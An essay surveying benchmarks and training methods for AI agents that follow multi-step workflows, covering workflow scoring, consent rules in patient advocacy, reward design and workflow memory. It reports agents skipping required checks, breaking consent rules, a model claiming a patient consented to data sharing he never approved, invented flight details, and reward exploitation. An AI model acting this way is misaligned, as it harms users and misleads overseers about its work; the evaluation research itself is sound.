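*Beyond IVR* (Balaji, Mishra and colleagues, 2026) presents JourneyBench, which has 703 customer-service conversations. Each procedure is a graph whose branches depend on tool results. In the loan procedure, the agent verifies the applicant's identity, evaluates credit, finances and risk, and then decides whether to approve the loan. An agent that skips the risk assessment and approves the loan gives the applicant what they wanted but breaks the lender's rules.

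A conversation scores 0 if any call is missing, extra or out of order. Otherwise, with $C_i$ correct arguments out of $E_i$ in call $i$, it scores

$$\frac{\sum_i C_i}{\sum_i E_i}.$$

Under this rule, the $80 refund would score 6/7, or 0.86, because only one of its seven arguments is wrong. If the reference sequence were A-B-C-D-E, the harmless reordering would score 0, even though the shop would want it to score higher than the refund.

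The strict part of the rule catches the important mistake of making calls that depend on a failed tool. The reference sequence omits those calls, so an agent that makes them scores 0. GPT-4o with the whole procedure in its prompt scored 0.87 when every tool worked but 0.51 when one failed. When a program gave it one step at a time, it scored 0.87 when every tool worked and 0.86 when one failed. An agent also scores 0 if the simulated customer ends the conversation too early, which Balaji and colleagues found happened in some cases.

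*AgentOrca* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2025) states each rule twice, in plain language for the agent and in code for the checker. Some rules require several checks, some accept either of two, such as a password or a social security number, and some prescribe an order. An agent passes a task only if it made no forbidden call, the database matches the one produced by the coded rules, and every required check came before the main action. The last condition fails an agent that correctly guesses whether to act instead of making the required checks. A later version, *SOPBench* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2025), covers seven domains instead of five. It is unrelated to Amazon's SOP-Bench.

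*EnterpriseOps-Gym* has 1,150 office tasks with policies the agent must follow, but it checks outcomes. The table gives the best results from each test.

| Benchmark | Tested by | What the checker compares | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|
| SOP-Bench | Nandi and colleagues | Final answer | Claude 4 Opus, 72.4% |
| JourneyBench | Balaji and colleagues | Sequence of calls, then arguments | GPT-4o, 0.72 with one step at a time, 0.56 with the whole procedure |
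| AgentOrca | Li and colleagues | Rule violations, database and required checks | GPT-4o, 69.1% overall; o1, 91.5% on healthcare, its only domain |
| EnterpriseOps-Gym | *EnterpriseOps-Gym* | Outcome | Claude Sonnet 4.5, 34.1% |

The percentages can't be compared across rows because the tasks differ as much as the checkers do. Within SOP-Bench alone, the best result varies from 57% to 100% depending on the procedure. All these models are at least a year old.

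### Correct results without the required checks

SOP-Bench's scores don't show how many correct answers came from following the procedure. In *One Step at a Time*, Schabert and Peters (2026) ran 13 SOP-Bench procedures with four open models and recorded the tool calls. They counted a correct answer as "grounded" if the model had called at least half the tools the task required.

When the models had the whole procedure in their prompt, 2.1% to 4.5% of all runs gave a correct answer that was not grounded. In the procedure for verifying a business, however, such answers made up 31% to 49% of each model's correct answers. Schabert and Peters write in their introduction that these runs used none of the prescribed tools, but their measure shows only that they used fewer than half. The measure is also lenient because an agent can skip half the checks, or do them after making its decision, and still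 count as having followed the procedure.

Rewriting the procedures more clearly, with exact tool names, thresholds and words such as "MUST", raised DeepSeek V3.2's accuracy from 61% to 83%. But the ungrounded share of its correct answers rose from 0.3% to 5.1%, apparently because the model could infer an answer from the precise text without calling the tools.

Scoring the final answer can also penalize an agent for following instructions. Schabert and Peters excluded a procedure for inspecting warehouse packages because one of its tools had a bug, and an agent that followed the procedure would have reached the wrong answer in 41% of cases.

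Similar problems affect τ-bench, which scores agents by the final state of the database. In *Beyond Task Completion*, Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026) had GPT-5 read the conversations, and they still counted a successful run as a success only if it also passed six tests. Four concern procedure: whether the agent's actions followed the rules, whether its statements about policy did, whether it did what it said it had done, and whether it reported data correctly. The other two check whether it respected the user's wishes and whether it answered every question.

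| Model | Retail: official score | Retail: with the six tests | Airline: official score | Airline: with the six tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 79% | 58% | 60% | 44% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 61% | 27% | 48% | 30% |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 68% | 16% | 40% | 9% |

The extra tests remove between 27% and 78% of the successes, and Kimi overtakes Mistral in retail. These results call for some caution because GPT-5 judged its own conversations as well as those of the other models. But Cao and colleagues read all 131 airline successes that GPT-5 had rejected and agreed with 94% to 95% of the rejections. Many of the rejections were for problems other than skipped steps. Mistral's were most often for wrong data, such as invented flight details.

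Workflow violations vary widely in seriousness. *Willful Disobedience* (2026) found at least one violation in 48 of 58 Claude 3.5 Sonnet runs (83%) that had a perfect score on τ²-Bench. The most common was messaging the user and calling a tool at the same time, which the rules forbid. In another violation, the agent correctly added $248 and $259 to get $507, but didn't use the required calculator. A score that fails a run for any violation would treat this the same as giving a refund to an unverified customer. The finding is therefore better evidence that checking only the final state misses violations than that 83% of these runs did harm.

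### Consent in patient advocacy

*BABA-Bench* (Vasudevan, Mehta and Sweeney, 2026) describes cases in which violations matter much more. Its 47 simulated cases, modelled on real ones, involve the work of patient advocates, who help people get care that a clinician has recommended, for instance by finding out which insurer will pay for a walker. Whenever the agent takes an action, a program checks that the agent has permission and evidence for it and that no rule prohibits it. The benchmark doesn't prescribe a sequence of calls.

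The table shows five of the 14 models, each with three runs per case.

| Model | Reached every required outcome | Also broke no rule | Share of successes with a violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 81.6% | 52.5% | 36% |
| Grok 4.6 | 66.0% | 52.5% | 20% |
| Kimi K3 | 61.7% | 36.9% | 40% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 60.3% | 49.6% | 18% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 53.9% | 46.1% | 14% |

Opus 5 leads Grok by almost 16 points on outcomes alone, but the lead disappears when runs must also follow the rules. With only 47 cases, the differences among the top six models on this stricter score are not statistically significant. The gap between the outcome score and the stricter score is much clearer. Of the 921 runs that reached every outcome, 254 (28%) broke a rule, and on the hardest cases the share was 45%.

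In one case, a patient wanted a mobility scooter. Opus 5 asked for permission to contact his primary care office, and he agreed. It later booked an evaluation at a wheelchair clinic, gave the clinic his date of birth and insurance number, and said that he had consented to this, although he had consented only to contact with the primary care office.

This run would pass a rule that only required a consent step before any data is shared. To catch the error, the rule must also compare arguments and check that the recipient is someone the patient has named. Scoring a workflow therefore depends on comparing argument values, just as scoring a single call does. Here, a loose match that treated "the clinic" and "the doctor's office" as the same recipient would hide the violation.

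Runs with a violation were longer than runs without one, averaging 80 steps against 56, so breaking rules did not appear to save time. Harder cases explain some of the difference, but when the same model had both a valid and an invalid run on the same case, the invalid run was still six steps longer on average. Agents were sometimes aware of the rule, since 29% of runs in which the agent had opened the guide to consent still had a permission violation, compared with 39% of the other runs.

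Many of the errors were systematic. In seven hard cases, 52 runs reached every outcome but none was valid, nearly always because the agents missed the same permission. Vasudevan and colleagues used a program to confirm that each case has a valid route, but they have no human baseline, so we don't know how many experienced advocates would also have missed these permissions.

Agents in this benchmark also have to discover most of the workflow, which is the harder part. When Vasudevan and colleagues gave two models a valid route, the share of runs that passed every check rose from 29.8% to 91.5% for Gemini 3.7 Flash and from 44.0% to 97.2% for Muse Spark 1.2. A low score on a benchmark where the workflow is hidden is therefore weak evidence that a model can't follow one.

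### Workflows with a fixed order

If a regulation allows only one order of steps, a reference sequence and a full set of constraints accept the same order, and the sequence is easier to write. For example, an AgentOrca rule for renewing vehicle insurance requires the agent to verify first that the user has a registered vehicle and then that the vehicle is insured. A scorer should reject the reverse order, even though both checks only read data and the result would be the same.

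Extra calls can matter as well. A second credit enquiry may lower a loan applicant's credit score, so a lender may want to fail an agent that makes one. Exact matching fails the agent without needing a special rule. It also gives auditors a simple standard to apply. In Schabert and Peters' tests, the smallest model, Ministral 3 8B, averaged 20 different tool sequences per procedure. Some were legitimate branches, but a supervisor would have had to examine each one to find out which.

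When the steps have a fixed order, a company can also enforce it in software. Schabert and Peters did this with a server that releases the next instruction only after the model reports finishing the current one. The share of runs that reached a correct answer without the required checks fell to between 0.2% and 0.3%. *Compile, Then Page* (Yu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) takes a related approach, turning the rules of a procedure into a program that guides the model through it.

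Enforcing the procedure lowered accuracy by 2.5 to 4.7 points for the three larger models in Schabert and Peters' study, since they could no longer look ahead or compensate for a mistake in the procedure. The server also can't guarantee that the model does the work it reports. When Schabert and Peters counted a run as compliant only if it used every expected tool, instead of half, the share of compliant runs was lower with the server for two models. It fell from 87% to 84% for GLM 5 and from 89% to 83% for Kimi K2.5.

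Many workflows fix the order of some steps but not others, like the refund procedure with its fixed first and last steps. A scorer can enforce only the order the rules require, but someone has to turn the manual into constraints. *MANTRA* (2026) automates much of this for manuals of more than 50 pages. It separately generates a model of the procedure's dependencies and a set of checks for each task, then uses a logic solver to test whether the two are consistent. The solver can find a contradiction between them, but not a misreading of the manual that appears in both, so someone who knows the procedure should still review the constraints.

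## Testing whether an agent has learned a workflow

Suppose a shop trains an agent on records of past refunds, and the agent then scores 80% on a set of refund cases. The agent may have learned the refund procedure, but it may also have known the procedure already, memorised the calls in the test, or learned only how the reference calls format dates and amounts. A single exact-match score is not enough to determine which of these happened.

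To show that it has learned a workflow, an agent has to score higher on new cases after training than it did before. It also has to do this without the written procedure in its prompt. Otherwise the test measures how well the agent follows instructions, as benchmarks of operating procedures do.

### A worked example with invented numbers

In the shop's procedure, the agent verifies the customer's identity, checks the return, the fraud flag and the refund history in any order, and then pays. The shop could test its agent on 100 cases as follows:

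1. Run the untrained agent on the cases.
2. Run the trained agent on the same cases.
3. Replace the customers, orders and amounts with new ones.
4. Rename the tools, so that `issue_refund` becomes `func_pod`, but keep their descriptions.
5. Change a step by telling the agent that a manager must now approve refunds above $50, and add a tool for requesting approval.

The untrained agent should take the last three versions too, because a changed version may simply be easier or harder than the original. For each version $v$, the gain is

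$$G_v = S_{\text{after},v} - S_{\text{before},v}.$$

Exact match alone can't show whether an agent has learned a workflow, because formatting habits carry over to new cases. If an agent learns to write dates as "2026-12-05", its exact-match score will rise on new values even if it could already follow the procedure. The shop therefore also needs a score that ignores harmless formatting differences, such as one that checks whether the agent followed the procedure's rules and reached the right outcome.

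The table shows what five agents might score before and after training, in percent. All the numbers are invented.

| What the agent did | Same cases, exact match | Same cases, rules and outcome | New values | Renamed tools | Changed step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knew the procedure already | 80 → 80 | 83 → 83 | 82 → 82 | 80 → 80 | 72 → 72 |
| Picked up the formatting | 30 → 80 | 82 → 83 | 81 → 82 | 80 → 80 | 71 → 72 |
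| Memorised the test calls | 30 → 80 | 34 → 83 | 33 → 35 | 32 → 33 | 28 → 27 |
| Learned one fixed routine | 30 → 80 | 34 → 83 | 33 → 79 | 32 → 75 | 28 → 30 |
| Learned the procedure | 30 → 80 | 34 → 83 | 33 → 80 | 32 → 76 | 28 → 68 |

All five agents end at 80% on exact match, and four of them gain the same 50 points. Only the agent in the last row gains a lot on every version. The agent with a fixed routine handles new customers and new names but pays without asking the manager. That might be acceptable in a shop that never changes its rules.

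Real agents will usually memorise some cases and also learn some of the workflow. If the rules-and-outcome score rises by 49 points on the original cases and by 30 on cases with new values, memorisation probably accounts for about 19 points of the original gain. With 100 cases, a score near 33% has a standard error of about 5 points, so small differences could be due to chance.

The new values should include uncommon ones. *Linguistic and Argument Diversity in Synthetic Data for Function-Calling Agents* points out that a few popular values, such as the ticker AAPL, are overrepresented in generated training data, and that US dollars dominate the currency arguments in the ToolAce dataset. A model could do well on such values and still fail on a small company's ticker.

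### The score before training

A poor score before training can make almost any training look effective. In the same paper, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's accuracy on BFCL rose from 38.3% to 85.2% after fine-tuning on 1,793 varied examples. But *Nemotron-Research-Tool-N1* (Zhang, Dong and colleagues, 2025), which used BFCL's official script, reports a much higher score for the same starting model.

| BFCL category | Starting model, diversity paper | Starting model, Zhang and colleagues | After fine-tuning, diversity paper |
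|---|---|---|---|
| One call, several functions to choose from | 53.0 | 93.5 | 91.0 |
| Parallel calls | 48.5 | 87.0 | 82.0 |
| Parallel calls to several functions | 34.5 | 83.5 | 80.0 |

In all three categories, the untrained model with the official script scores higher than the fine-tuned one. The most likely explanation is that the untrained model often wrote its calls in a format that the diversity paper's set-up could not parse, and that fine-tuning fixed this. The paper's comparison between training sets is more reliable, because all the models had the same starting point and were evaluated on the same test. Training on the varied data gave 85.2%, compared with 77.8% for ToolAce and 77.1% for APIGen.

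Zhang and colleagues' paper has a similar problem. It gives two scores for their 7-billion-parameter starting model, 67.5% and 77.0%. The trained model scores 84.8%, so the gain is about 17 points or about 8, depending on which starting score is used.

### Tasks generated at test time

Memorisation is hard to rule out with public benchmarks because a model may have seen the requests and answers during training. *Towards Reliable Benchmarking* avoids this with FuncBenchGen, a program that creates each task when the test begins. The model gets some known values, a target value to find, and a list of functions with random names such as `func_yep`. Each function produces one value that other functions may need. The model must work out from the schemas which functions to call and in what order.

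Every value is a random three-digit number, so a blind guess at the final value has roughly a 1 in 900 chance of passing. A function given the wrong inputs returns a wrong number without warning. The program scores only the final value, so a model may take any route to it.

GPT-5 solved 72.5% of tasks that needed five functions, 38.2% of those that needed ten, and 15.0% of those that needed twenty. The five-function result implies an accuracy of about 94% per call. At that rate, GPT-5 would have solved 53% of the ten-function tasks and 28% of the twenty-function tasks, so its accuracy per call was lower on the longer tasks. Irrelevant functions that accepted the same types of value as the relevant ones also lowered scores. GPT-5 is more than a year old, and current models would presumably do better.

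In one of the paper's experiments, GPT-5's success on five-function tasks with such distractors rose from 62.5% to 81.3% when each function's reply also listed all the values found so far. The list contained nothing new, and nobody had trained the model. A before-and-after test of learning therefore has to keep the prompts and the tools' replies the same.

FuncBenchGen measures whether a model can work out an unfamiliar workflow, not whether it has learned one. It could be adapted to measure learning by letting an agent practise on one set of functions and then testing it on the same set with new values, with new names, and finally with one function replaced.

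### Exact match as a training reward

Developers also use exact match to train models. In supervised fine-tuning, a model learns to reproduce the text of stored reference calls. In reinforcement learning, the model generates its own calls, a program gives each one a reward, and training makes calls with higher rewards more likely. Zhang and colleagues use exact match as the reward and also require a fixed output format.

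This is more flexible than supervised fine-tuning because the arguments may come in any order. But the reward also trains the model to match the reference's spelling. A model that writes "IL" where the reference has "Illinois" gets 0 and gradually learns to write "Illinois", whether or not the tool needs the full name.

Many of these studies use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). The model writes a group of answers to the same request, and each answer $i$ with reward $r_i$ gets an advantage of

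$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}.$$

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. If all the answers get the same reward, the advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from that request. With an all-or-nothing reward, this happens often on hard requests. A model that gets a request right 5% of the time has a 66% chance ($0.95^8$) of failing all eight attempts in a group.

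Partial credit gives the model something to learn from in such groups. *ToolRL* (Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues, 2025) rewards the tool name, the parameter names and each value separately. One call with $k$ parameters can earn up to $1 + 1 + k$ points. The paper rescales this score to run from −3 to 3, then adds 1 for a correct format. *SFT or RL for Tool-Calling Agents?* (Laskar, Fu and Bhushan TN, 2026) gives 0.2 for the format, 0.3 for tool names and 0.5 for arguments. The table applies these rules to the stock order from BFCL, which has four parameters. It rescales the *ToolRL* rewards to run from 0 to 1, which does not affect the advantages.

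| Output | All or nothing | Qian and colleagues | Laskar and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct order | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| "Sell" instead of "Buy" | 0 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| Right tool, all four values wrong | 0 | 0.43 | 0.50 |
| Unreadable | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Both partial rewards treat selling the stock as nearly right. Dividing by the standard deviation can make this worse. In a group of four with one "Sell" order and three unreadable outputs, the "Sell" order gets an advantage of $\sqrt{3}$, or 1.73, the same as a correct order would get in its place. Partial credit helps a weak model learn to write orders, but it can also encourage wrong ones until the model produces some correct ones.

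### Two conflicting results on partial credit

Qian and colleagues found that partial credit works better than an all-or-nothing reward, while Zhang and colleagues found the opposite. Each pair of BFCL scores in the table lists the partial-credit score first. Zhang and colleagues' overall figure averages only single-turn categories, so it isn't comparable with the other overall figures.

| Model | Overall | Non-live calls | Refusing irrelevant tools |
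|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B (Qian and colleagues) | 46.2 / 36.7 | 78.0 / 76.4 | 56.4 / 12.2 |
| Qwen2.5-3B (Qian and colleagues) | 53.0 / 51.4 | 81.6 / 79.5 | 84.9 / 77.8 |
| Llama-3.2-3B (Qian and colleagues) | 44.1 / 36.0 | 74.4 / 52.0 | 62.2 / 61.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B (Zhang and colleagues) | 82.6 / 84.8 | 88.5 / 89.3 | not in the comparison |

For the smallest Qwen model, the all-or-nothing reward barely affected the accuracy of non-live calls. The overall score fell mainly because the model stopped refusing when no tool was suitable. Only the Llama model became much worse at writing calls.

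The partial rewards also differed. Zhang and colleagues gave 0.2 for the format and 0.2 for the function's name but nothing for individual arguments, so a model could score 0.4 without getting any argument value right. They attribute the weaker result to the model exploiting such superficial cues. Their model was also larger, and a model that often gets whole calls right needs partial credit less. The two results are therefore compatible, and a developer with a small model has more reason to try partial credit. A third option is to change the strictness during training, which Tool-Zero does, according to the overview in *MATCH* (2026).

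A rising reward during training is poor evidence of learning. Qian and colleagues found that models given some supervised fine-tuning before reinforcement learning earned higher rewards during it but did worse on the benchmarks than models without the fine-tuning. The 3-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 46.4% overall on BFCL with the fine-tuning and 53.0% without it.

Gains on single calls also did little to improve performance on longer tasks. Reinforcement learning raised the same model's accuracy on non-live calls from 42.5% to 81.6%, but its multi-turn score only from 1.0% to 3.8%. The 7-billion-parameter model improved more on multi-turn tasks, from 4.3% to 18.1%. Its overall BFCL score rose by 16 points, but it gained only about 2 points each on API-Bank and Bamboogle, a set of questions that the model answers with a search tool. Qian and colleagues score Bamboogle by the final answer.

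One reason may be how these studies prepare their data. *SpaceTools* (2025) describes the usual procedure, which splits a record of $T$ turns into $T$ examples. In each example, the model predicts only the next call from the reference history, so it gets no practice in correcting its own mistakes. Qian and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues both split their multi-step data this way.

Qian and colleagues prepared their models for unfamiliar tools. A quarter of their 4,000 training examples had random tool and parameter names, so the models had to rely on the descriptions.

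### Supervised and reinforcement learning with one scoring function

In September 2026, Laskar and colleagues published a more systematic comparison. They trained six Qwen3 models, from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, using supervised fine-tuning alone, GRPO alone, or one followed by the other on separate halves of the data. The training data came from xLAM, ToolACE, Glaive or a mixture of the three. They then tested every trained model on 1,000 held-out examples from each dataset, scoring the results by exact match.

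Before splitting the data into training and test sets, the team removed near-duplicates, identified by the user's request and the tool names. This removed 58.5% of Glaive. If the team had split the original data at random, many test examples would have had a near copy in the training set, and a model could have scored well from memory.

In Laskar and colleagues' results, supervised fine-tuning was best in 15 of the 18 cases where a model was tested on the same dataset it was trained on. GRPO was best in 25 of the 36 cases where the test dataset was absent from training, with an average lead over supervised fine-tuning of 1.4 points. The paper reports a smaller advantage for GRPO, which was best in 29 of 54 cases with an average lead of less than one point, because it also counts 18 cases where models were trained on a mixture of all three datasets.

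The next table, calculated from the paper's scores, compares each trained model with the same model before training. It leaves out the mixture.

| Training method | Average change, own dataset | Average change, other datasets | Improved on other datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | +7.1 points | −2.0 points | 11 of 36 |
| GRPO | +4.2 points | −0.6 points | 26 of 36 |
| Supervised, then GRPO | +4.3 points | −3.8 points | 9 of 36 |

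A developer who tested only on the training dataset would choose supervised fine-tuning, although it made most models slightly worse on the other datasets. GRPO's average change on the other datasets is negative only because the scores of three models trained on ToolACE fell sharply on xLAM, one of them from 76.6% to 41.4%. Without those three, the average change would be +1.6 points.

These results help reconcile the study with that of Zhang and colleagues, who trained on 5,518 ToolACE examples and tested on a different dataset, BFCL. GRPO scored 83.2% and supervised fine-tuning with written reasoning scored 82.7%. Laskar and colleagues also usually found GRPO ahead when the test dataset differed from the training dataset.

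In the September study, supervised fine-tuning used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged, while GRPO appears to have updated all the weights. The team also tried supervised fine-tuning of all the weights on the 4-billion-parameter model. It scored 80.4% on xLAM, 22.8% on ToolACE and 44.1% on Glaive, compared with 83.3%, 25.5% and 46.1% for GRPO. Some of the advantage of supervised fine-tuning may therefore come from LoRA.

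Laskar and colleagues used the same scoring function for GRPO's reward and for the final test. The reward gives partial credit and the test reports exact match, but both compare values in the same way, ignoring case and treating a number in quotation marks as a number. So neither the reward nor the test penalizes the quotation marks in `amount="150"`, even though a strict tool would reject that value.

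The shared function should favor GRPO, because supervised fine-tuning never uses it. Supervised fine-tuning led on its own datasets despite this disadvantage, which makes that lead more convincing. GRPO's lead on other datasets is less convincing, because the same function scores all three tests and a model that has adapted to its conventions would benefit on each.

A mistake in the function would affect both training and testing, and there is some reason to suspect one from the scores. In 73% of Glaive's training examples, the right response is to call no tool. If the test examples are similar and the test gives credit for refusing, as the reward does, a model that never called a tool would score about 73%, but the highest Glaive score in the study is 48.3%. On ToolACE, such a model would score about 56%, but the best model scored 33.1%. The test may contain a different mix of examples or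 score refusals differently, or the models may call tools far too often. Scores from a separate checker would help to decide between these explanations. The paper mentions BFCL and API-Bank in its appendix but reports no results from either.

Even with a perfect scoring function, the study would show little about workflows. All of xLAM and more than 95% of ToolACE are single-turn, and Glaive's conversations contain only 0.34 calls on average. Changing the dataset changes the tools, the values and the style of the requests at once, so the cause of a drop in score is hard to identify.

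### Workflows stored in memory

An agent can also learn without changing its weights, by storing notes on how it solved earlier tasks. *Agent Workflow Memory* (Wang, Mao and colleagues, 2024) introduced an influential early version of this method for agents that use websites. If a language model judges that the agent succeeded at a task, the agent extracts a short routine from the record, such as searching for a product, and replaces specific details with placeholders. Later prompts include the stored routines. For example, an agent with a routine for finding a place by name could build on it to find the place's zip code.

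Wang and colleagues tested the method with GPT-4 on two benchmarks. WebArena checks whether the agent has completed the task. Mind2Web compares each step with a recorded human one and counts a task as successful only if every step matches, so its task score is a form of exact-sequence matching. On WebArena, they compared the method with BrowserGym using the same page format, and on Mind2Web they compared it with MindAct. The table shows results for the version that learned during the test.

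| Test | Score | Comparison agent | With workflow memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebArena, all 812 tasks | Task completed | 15.0% | 35.5% |
| WebArena, one task per template | Task completed | 20.5% | 33.2% |
| Mind2Web, new tasks | Steps matched | 36.2% | 43.6% |
| | All steps matched | 2.0% | 4.0% |
| Mind2Web, new websites | Steps matched | 30.1% | 33.9% |
| | All steps matched | 2.0% | 1.6% |
| Mind2Web, new subject areas | Steps matched | 18.6% | 35.5% |
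| | All steps matched | 1.0% | 1.7% |

WebArena's makers created many tasks by filling the same template with different details, so a routine learned from one task may solve others from that template. Wang and colleagues therefore repeated the test with only one task from each template. The gain shrank from 20.5 to 12.7 points, which suggests that about three fifths of it does not depend on repeated templates. This is good evidence that what the agent learned carries over to new tasks, at least on the same websites.

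On new websites in Mind2Web, the agent matched more steps but fewer whole sequences. Complete matches were so rare that the drop from 2.0% to 1.6% may well be chance. Even in new subject areas, where step matching nearly doubled, fewer than 2% of tasks matched completely. The 24.6% improvement that the paper's abstract reports for Mind2Web refers to steps, while the 51.1% for WebArena refers to completed tasks and uses a stronger version of BrowserGym as its baseline.

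The memory also made some agents follow their routines too rigidly. On Mind2Web, they chose the right page element more often but did slightly worse at choosing what to do with it, which Wang and colleagues attribute to following a routine where it didn't fit. The researchers also tried turning each routine into a single action that runs without interruption. A flight-booking routine then failed when the website listed nearby airports after the agent entered "New York", because the routine had no step for choosing one. This resembles the changed step in the shop's test.

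Later systems store other kinds of experience. *Trajectory-Informed Memory Generation for Self-Improving Agent Systems* (2026) criticizes workflow memory for learning only from successes and describes ReasoningBank, which also draws lessons from failures. *Compiling Agent Traces into Typed Workflows for Cheaper and Faster Execution* (2026) points out that a language model still decides every step in most such systems. That paper instead turns successful runs into a program that calls a model only where a step requires it.

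Stored experience makes testing easier because a developer can delete it and run the agent again. If the score stays up, the memory did not cause the improvement. The developer can also search the memory for answers to test cases, which is much harder to do with a model's weights.

### Written skills and scientific workflows

People can also write the notes for an agent. Balis, Orzechowski and colleagues (2026) tested this on genetics research in *From Research Question to Scientific Workflow*. A scientific workflow is a pipeline of programs that process data in a set order. In their system, a language model turns a scientist's request into a few parameters, such as populations, chromosomes and gene regions, and ordinary code builds the pipeline from them. Experts write "Skills", documents that list details such as the code for each population and the coordinates of each region.

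The team scored 150 requests by exact match on all fields together.

| Model | No Skills | Vocabulary only | All Skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 44.0% | 80.0% | 83.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 39.3% | 78.7% | 80.0% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 27.4% | 70.7% | 62.0% |

Most of the gain comes from the vocabulary documents. Without them, a model has to recall exact coordinates on the human genome, and the models scored between 0% and 10% on requests that name only a disease or a research topic. Exact match is reasonable here because a slightly wrong coordinate selects different data. The pipeline's steps are in the code, so the models learned no procedure, and they would presumably lose the gain without the documents. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the requests, which may have improved its score, although a genetics specialist checked them.

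Balis and colleagues cite two earlier results as evidence that models struggle with scientific workflows. One, which they attribute to *Do Large Language Models Speak Scientific Workflows?* (Yildiz and Peterka, 2024), is that adding examples to the prompt raised the accuracy of workflow configuration from about 30% to 80%. However, that paper measures how closely the generated text matches a reference, using BLEU and ChrF, a similar measure that compares short strings of characters. A score of 80 on either scale does not mean that 80% of the configurations work. Balis and colleagues also list five workflow systems in their summary, but only one of them, Parsl, is among the five that Yildiz and Peterka tested.

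Without examples in the prompt, the four models in the original study averaged 39.8 on BLEU for configuration files. The average was 60.0 for ADIOS2, a widely used system, but only 25.0 for Henson. Yildiz and Peterka suspect that the models' training data contained more documentation for ADIOS2. When the task was to add Henson's commands to existing code, OpenAI's o3 wrote `henson_put` where Henson uses `henson_save_int`. The program would fail because `henson_put` doesn't exist. A character-based score would still count the characters the two names share. If examples in a prompt teach a model to imitate the look of a configuration file, its similarity score can rise a good deal before any file works.

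The other result is that GPT-4o reached 93% structural accuracy on workflows for Galaxy, a graphical platform for biological data analysis, but none of the workflows ran without manual correction. Balis and colleagues attribute this result to *From Prompt to Pipeline* (Alam and Roy, 2025) and say that the prompts contained examples. But Alam and Roy describe three other kinds of prompt: plain instructions, instructions to act as an expert, and requests to reason step by step. Their abstract is fairly favorable overall, lists Gemini 2.5 Flash as the most accurate model on Galaxy, and mentions neither the 93% nor the failure to run. Balis and colleagues also give the paper a different subtitle, so they may have used another version or confused two papers.

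So neither figure is safe to cite from the summary alone. A workflow can have nearly all the right steps and still not run, for example because one step produces a file that the next cannot read. To test whether examples help, a study would have to run workflows generated with and without them on new data and compare the results.
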